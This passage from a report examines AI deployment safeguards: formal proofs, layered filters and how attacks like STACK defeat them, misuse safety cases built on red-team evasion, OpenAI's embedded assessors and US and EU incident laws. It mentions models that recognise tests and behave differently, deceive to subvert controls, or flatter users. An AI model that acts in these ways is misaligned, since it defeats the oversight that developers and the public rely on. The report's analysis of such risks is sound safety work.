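This avoids having to predict people, but it can make the system very cautious. Suppose a car brakes at 5 meters per second squared and has no reaction delay. If a pedestrian might step out 2 meters ahead, the car can go no faster than √(2 × 5 × 2), or about 4.5 meters per second (16 kilometers per hour). If the model excludes such pedestrians, the car can go faster, but the guarantee no longer covers them. The problem is worse for a chatbot, because almost any useful answer could do harm if the user might do anything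 with it.

In a reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a co-author of an essay on provably safe AI accepts most of Dickson's specific points but not the conclusion. The reply argues that the coming decade will bring much more powerful adversaries and AI systems much better at mathematics, so past difficulties with formal methods may be a poor guide to the future. *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, describes researchers who extracted an addition algorithm from a trained network, rewrote it as ordinary code and proved that it adds any numbers correctly. The speaker calls this a toy example but argues that the law should forbid artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as it forbids selling drugs without them. Such a law might amount to a ban for now, because nobody has produced such a bound for a general-purpose model.

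### What Safeguarded AI has produced

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the country's largest practical test of these ideas. Dalrymple launched it in 2024 to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The program also aimed to build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that would check its outputs against a specification. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were to develop methods for providing the mathematical guarantees.

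The program has since changed a great deal. In an interview published in November 2025, ARIA's leadership said it had stopped choosing a team to develop specialized AI because ordinary models would probably soon have the necessary abilities (ARIA, 2025). ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to software tools and canceled the second phase of its projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann, who now directs the program, adds in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

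By December 2026 the results were mostly groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least seven completed theory projects, which contribute to a common mathematical language for models, specifications and proofs. A supply-chain team interviewed more than 80 people in the drug industry, built mathematical models of their processes and began working with industrial partners. ARIA has also committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. The program page reports no AI system operating under a guarantee of the kind proposed in 2024. The program runs until the end of 2027, so these results are interim, but it now focuses on areas where specifications are easier to write.

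The thesis still includes checks during operation. Ammann wants software to compare incoming observations with the mathematical model and alert people to anomalies. Some applications would combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup, with a guarantee covering all three together.

### What cheaper proofs change

Until recently, the labor of writing proofs was itself a large obstacle. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann expected AI to remove it. Language models make mistakes, but these matter little here because a small checking program rejects invalid proofs and the model tries again. In September 2026 Claude wrote a complete, 13-million-line computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

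The following month, Anthropic and the company Theorem applied this ability to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. By comparison, the proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. But that proof showed that the program does what its specification requires, while most of the new proofs show only that programs don't crash.

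The researchers started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs and check for crashes. Each test already contains a simple specification that no input should cause a crash. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that software converted these tests into formal statements, which Claude proved for every input up to 64 megabytes. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, too many to test. The proofs total about 180 million lines, and the work exposed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

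EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits of the proofs. They cover 239 test programs, compiled for RISC-V chips and running in a simplified model of Linux. Most phones and servers use other kinds of chip, and an application may call a library in ways that the tests don't. Faulty hardware can also make correct software fail. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips.

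Even so, this substantially advances deployment safety. Gates, filters and the barriers around agents are all software, and a common operating assumption is that it has no exploitable flaws. Suppose that such flaws account for 0.004 of d, the 0.01 chance that an assumption fails. If proofs removed them, d would fall to 0.006, and the bound on total risk would fall from about 0.001 to 0.0006. This reduction is far larger than the company would get from a perfect proof of the original property. Proofs that take few resources to produce also make it practical to verify the software again after every update.

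Formal proofs don't provide the specification. If a company asks only for a program that returns a sorted list, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement. The company also has to specify that the output contains the same items as the input. Ammann argues that as AI takes over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine those more carefully.

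Some software already has a specification. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the format's published standard. No comparable standard defines harmless medical advice. A company could prove that its medical assistant never opens another patient's record, but it would still need doctors to judge the advice.

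## How the controls are checked: tests, safety cases and legal duties

Most controls on a released system have no proof that they work, so people have to judge them by how they perform. A developer can describe that performance with six measures, and outsiders need the same numbers to judge the developer.

| Measure | How to get it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic covered | Count the requests that pass through the control, including those from partners and internal tools | The count leaves out a product that nobody remembered to connect. |
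| Misses | Stage misuse and count what gets through | Real attackers may be more inventive than the staged ones. |
| False alarms | Have people review a random sample of alarms | A low number may only mean that the threshold is too high. |
| Time from fault to alert | Plant a fault, or reconstruct past incidents from logs | Faults that nobody noticed have no alert time, so they drop out of the average. |
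| Time from alert to stop | Time it in drills and real incidents | The company may start the clock at the decision and leave out the hours before it. |
| Drill results | Run unannounced exercises, some of them at night with senior staff absent | Staff who know the date will prepare. |

A filter's catch rate has to be read together with its coverage. If a filter covers 80% of traffic and catches 95% of the misuse in that traffic, it catches 76% of all misuse, assuming misuse is spread evenly. Attackers who learn which route has no filter will move there, and the share of misuse caught could then fall toward zero.

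OpenAI's figures are 30 minutes for an internal alert and 35 seconds for halting a research model. Even an instant halt would shorten the total by less than 2%, so the company should work on faster alerts first.

Drills are the only way to measure a response that a company has never had to make. A company cannot run enough drills to show that the failure rate is low, so they are probably more useful for finding out what goes wrong than for estimating how often it does.

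### Why layers can't simply be multiplied

Developers usually stack several controls, so that an attack has to get past all of them. Suppose that the model's own refusals, a filter and an offline review each miss 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If all three miss the same attacks, the share is 10%, and two of the layers add nothing. Each layer's own miss rate is 10% in both cases, so testing the layers separately can't show which case applies.

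A small overlap is enough to spoil the calculation. Suppose that 1% of attacks defeat every layer, perhaps because they use an obscure code that none of the layers was trained on. The layers miss the other attacks independently, at a rate of 9.1%, which keeps each layer's overall miss rate at 10%. The combined rate is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.0107, or about 1.1%

This is 11 times the figure for independent layers. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would reduce it only to about 1.0%.

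The developer can avoid assuming that the layers fail independently by testing each layer on the attacks that got past the earlier ones. If 100 of 1,000 staged attacks get past the first layer, 40 of those get past the second and 20 of those get past the third, the combined miss rate is 2%. By the rule of three, confirming a rate as low as 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent staged attacks, with none getting past all three layers.

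Attackers also look for attacks that get past several layers. In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues filtered a model's inputs and outputs, and standard attacks then failed on every request in a set of catastrophic-misuse requests. They next developed attacks against each layer in turn and combined them, which succeeded 71% of the time. Hiding from users which layer blocked them would help. Layers that rely on different information, such as an identity check and a text classifier, are also less likely to fail on the same attack.

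### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

A safety case has to show how much harm will follow from a given miss rate. While a model lacks a dangerous ability, its developer can argue that it is safe for that reason alone. Once the model has the ability, the developer needs what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls a control safety case, which argues that the safeguards are sufficient.

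Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through such a case for a hypothetical AI assistant. The threat is a novice, meaning someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who wants to cause large-scale harm. The claim is that the assistant adds no more than a set amount to the expected harm. The developer gathers the evidence as follows:

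1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask.
2. A red team, whose members earn money by getting past the safeguards, tries to obtain answers to them. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards).
3. For each tester, the developer plots the requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. Testers who would have lost their accounts keep them, but the developer adds the time it would take to get a new one, which a separate team measures.
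4. The developer combines these curves and extends them, to estimate the evasion time E(r) that someone needs for r requests.

An "uplift model" turns that time into risk. Let a be the number of attempts a year, D the expected damage from a successful one, T the time that a novice is willing to invest, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. Then

expected harm per year = a × D × average of p(T)

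The developer calculates this for a world without the assistant and for a world with it, and the difference is the harm that the assistant adds. Safeguards enter through p. A novice who makes Q useful requests a day needs r/Q days for r requests if there are no safeguards. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days:

p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q)

In the invented example below, every month of useful work requires another two months of evasion. Someone who spends three months therefore gets one month's work done and has the same 0.1% chance of success as someone who spends one month with an unprotected assistant.

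| Time invested | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with an unprotected assistant | Success with a safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 0.5% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Average | | 0.065% | 0.51% | 0.11% |

If there are 20 attempts a year and each success causes $10 billion of damage, expected harm is $130 million a year with no assistant, $1.02 billion with an unprotected assistant and $220 million with a safeguarded one. The unprotected assistant adds $890 million a year and the safeguarded one adds $90 million. If the developer's limit on added harm is $100 million a year, the safeguarded assistant is within it.

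It would fail if there were 25 attempts a year instead of 20, and nobody knows the number that precisely. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and much of the evidence in their outline is expert judgment. They warn that adding cautious assumptions isn't a full solution, because evaluations that keep raising false alarms burden companies unnecessarily. The model still seems useful for showing which guesses matter most. Here, the developer would learn that its decision depends on the number of attempts, and could look for better evidence of that number.

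### Findings that would void the case

The argument also has to hold after release, when far more people are looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep working throughout deployment, searching the internet and buying methods on black markets as a real attacker might. If the estimate is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

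Clymer and colleagues chose a month arbitrarily, but they tested it with a simulation in which someone discovers a universal jailbreak and the safeguards suddenly stop working. With the example settings, risk takes three months to cross the limit, because novices need time to make use of the help. A month is therefore fast enough for that threat, but it would be far too slow for an attack that takes a few days. They leave such threats as an open problem.

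Each claim in the case can fail separately:

| Claim | Finding that would undermine it |
|---|---|
| Only one route to large-scale harm matters. | The model turns out to help with another route, perhaps after gaining a new tool. |
| The testers are better at evasion than real novices. | An amateur publishes a method that the testers missed. |
| The safeguards in use are at least as strong as those tested. | The company has loosened a filter, or a partner runs the model without it. |
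| The model behaves the same in tests and in use. | Researchers find that it recognizes tests and refuses more often in them. |
| The company can correct a problem within a month. | A drill takes six weeks. |
| The safeguards stay in place. | Someone steals the weights and removes them. |

Some of these findings, such as a new jailbreak that shortens the time needed to evade the safeguards, only require the developer to recalculate the risk. But if the weights are stolen, the safety case no longer holds, because none of the safeguards around the hosted model apply to the copy.

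The claim about tests has probably weakened since 2025. Clymer and colleagues dismissed the possibility of a model faking good behavior under test for two reasons. The first was that models didn't seem able to do it reliably enough, but Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behavior. The second reason, that a model is unlikely to have goals that favor helping amateur attackers, still seems sound, but it wouldn't apply to a safety case about the model's own misconduct.

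### Safety cases that change with operating data

In most industries, engineers write the safety case before a product enters service and seldom revise it. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposed tying the safety case's claims to measurements that software can check continually. The idea comes from self-driving cars, where such a measurement is called a safety performance indicator. Each indicator has a threshold, and when a measurement crosses it, the company knows which claims to re-examine.

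For the hypothetical assistant, one indicator could be the median time that red-team members need per harmful answer. If the case assumes at least 20 hours and the median falls to 12, the software would mark the claim about evasion time as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it. Other indicators could be the share of traffic that passes through the filter and the longest response time in the last five drills. Software can't check every claim this way. It can't measure whether the requests still represent what attackers want, for example, so people have to review such claims on a schedule.

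OpenAI doesn't think it can write fully rigorous safety cases yet. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star". The company wants structured safety documentation to be required before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it says matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power is hard because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability.

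That is a fair account of the difficulty. An aircraft maker can draw on decades of failure data for similar parts, while a new model may do things its predecessor couldn't. But OpenAI has kept releasing models. The guidelines also concern training, so they don't directly cover the safeguards on products already in use.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

A company that writes its own safety case tends to find it convincing. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations would examine its work from inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the announcement.

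| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behavior | Two reports |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its monitors missed | Versions saved during training, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Terms not given in the announcement's description |
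| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning, transcripts and safety case documents | One report, covering released models only |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Model internals, through its own platform | Lessons from the work, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the pilot. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December. They can ask for more access during that time, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves which staff take part. Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control of its report. OpenAI may ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can say publicly if these affected its conclusions. Transluce will also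 report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

Disagreements go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go directly to the committee, which will get the unredacted report. The committee is independent of the company's management but part of OpenAI's governance, so no outsider makes the final decision.

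The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters because these are the models outsiders already know least about. Transluce will test at least one of them. If it finds a serious problem, the committee will learn of it but the public won't, at least under this agreement.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI can't demand that Apollo redact a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish something it learned in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

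These rights are better than the ones testers had a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces contract terms that required testers to submit research for written approval before publishing it. OpenAI said it reviewed such work for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but a tester who disagreed had no stated right to tell readers what was missing.

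Critics say the program gives assessors less access than OpenAI promised. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded assessment yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

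Internal messages contain a lot of unrelated private conversation, so some limits on assessors' access to them are reasonable. But employees often know about a weak control long before it appears in a document, and an assessor who can meet only approved people may never learn to ask about it.

The program also leaves out much of deployment safety. OpenAI says the initial assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use. They may show whether OpenAI's monitors would detect a misbehaving agent in its own research, but they won't show how quickly the company would restrict a product that customers were misusing.

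GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A six-week visit covers only one period, and a company can change its monitoring the week after. Following an earlier stress test, METR plans a second exercise to test OpenAI's monitoring itself. Repeated tests of this kind come closest to independently measuring what monitoring misses.

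### Legal duties in three jurisdictions

OpenAI invited its assessors and could stop inviting them, whereas legal duties don't depend on a company's consent. The European Union, California and New York have each passed laws on the most capable models. The European duties come from the AI Act, and developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | New York's RAISE Act |
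|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| What counts as an incident | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain deception of the developer by a model | Nearly the same as California |
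| Deadline for the first report | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours |
| If people are in imminent danger | No separate deadline in the Code | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Monitoring after release | The Code requires it | No separate duty, but large developers must follow their own published frameworks | As in California |
| Power to order restriction or withdrawal | The European Commission | None in the act | None in the reporting and penalty rules |

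The Code gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement. Signatories must also monitor their models after release to check that the risks remain acceptable, and give independent evaluators free access for that purpose. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and a company that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way.

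The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify and respond to incidents.

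The duty to monitor is therefore roughly whatever a company has promised. The state can penalize a company for breaking its promise, but this gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague. For example, "we review alerts promptly" is much harder to break than "we review every alert within four hours."

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) starts the 72-hour clock when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a developer can't gain time by delaying the determination. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California has a similar requirement.

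The American definitions are narrow. Nobody has reported a death or injury from the Hugging Face break-in, and a loss of control without an injury doesn't meet New York's definition by itself. The incident would count only if the models had used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls, outside a test designed to elicit it, in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute each of these conditions. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o would almost certainly not have counted.

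The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit the Hugging Face case better, although it is unclear how far European rules apply to a model that was still in testing. A narrow definition keeps the number of reports manageable, but near misses are the best source of information about rare disasters, and the American laws let companies decide whether to report most of them.

### Who can order a model withdrawn

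Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Such an order works for a hosted model, but not for copies of open weights that people already have.

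New York relies on penalties. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the law's revenue threshold. In November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

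New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026) bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so the condition does not depend on how dangerous the model is.

State legislators had wanted stricter rules. The version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the legislature later replaced that text with the present one. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully and to undergo annual audits.

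In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would strengthen the federal government's position. The bill would create a testing program at the Department of Energy and forbid companies to deploy an advanced system unless they took part. Violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, which would deter companies far more than a single fine. But the bill mainly requires testing and leaves permanent rules to a later plan, so a company that took part could still release a model that did badly in the tests.

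The American government can already force a withdrawal by other means, as the Fable 5 shutdown showed. But an order designed for a different purpose can be much broader than the risk requires. This is a reason to create a specific withdrawal power with stated grounds, a standard of evidence and a quick appeal.

### Is company self-reporting enough?

Some self-reporting is unavoidable, because the company has the logs, but a company can report only the incidents it detects. Suppose two companies each have ten serious incidents a year. One monitors carefully and reports eight, while the other monitors carelessly and reports two, so the careless company appears four times safer. Incident counts therefore mean little without an estimate of the share of incidents each company would catch. Outsiders could estimate that share by staging incidents and counting how many the company detects.

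The public won't be able to make even the simple comparison, because New York exempts incident reports from its freedom of information law. From 2028 the state will publish an annual summary with anonymized and aggregated figures, which could show that incidents are rising but not at which company. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) allows the state office to add reporting or publication requirements, including on information after an incident, so more information could become public without a new law.

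Developers have reasonable grounds for some secrecy, because a report that explains how to get past a filter helps attackers until the filter is repaired. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for outside assessors include time to fix a problem before publication. Security researchers commonly give software companies 90 days, then publish whether or not the flaw is fixed. A fixed limit like that would protect users without letting a company suppress the finding.

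Trade secrets are harder to handle. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* drew on internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic's reason may be good, but readers have to trust METR's judgment, though this is still better than having to trust only Anthropic's.

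OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* goes beyond self-reporting and calls for harmonized rules on transparency and accountability, and for public institutions that can test models before release and support independent assessments. It also argues that governments should now set the safeguards people agree on and strengthen them later. Safety advocates mostly accept this direction but want outsiders to have a right of access. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an auditing organization led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information.

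Opponents of regulation object mainly to the number of separate rules. In his executive order of December 2025, President Trump argued that 50 state regimes would make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. This objection is fairly weak against the current reporting duties. New York copied most of California's definitions, its broader duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and it can accept a report filed under an equivalent federal rule. The objection will be stronger if states begin to require different audits of the same model.

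Another objection is that such laws can create false confidence. California's governor made this argument when he vetoed SB 1047, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. The argument also applies to reporting laws, because a company can file every document on time while its monitoring misses most misuse.

The best answer to that objection is to test the controls in ways the company can't prepare for. MINT Research describes an arrangement in which Google can't see the evaluator's test prompts. An auditor could do something similar after release by sending staged misuse through ordinary accounts and recording whether anyone responds, and how fast. The company would need to agree to these accounts in advance without knowing which ones they are.

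Illinois may be the first state to move toward requiring outside checks. MINT Research says auditors' access to non-public information is becoming a legal obligation, and notes that AVERI endorsed the bill that became the state's SB 315. The law takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). How well the checks work will depend largely on who chooses the auditor. If the company does, and can switch auditors the following year, an auditor who wants to keep the work has a reason to be lenient.
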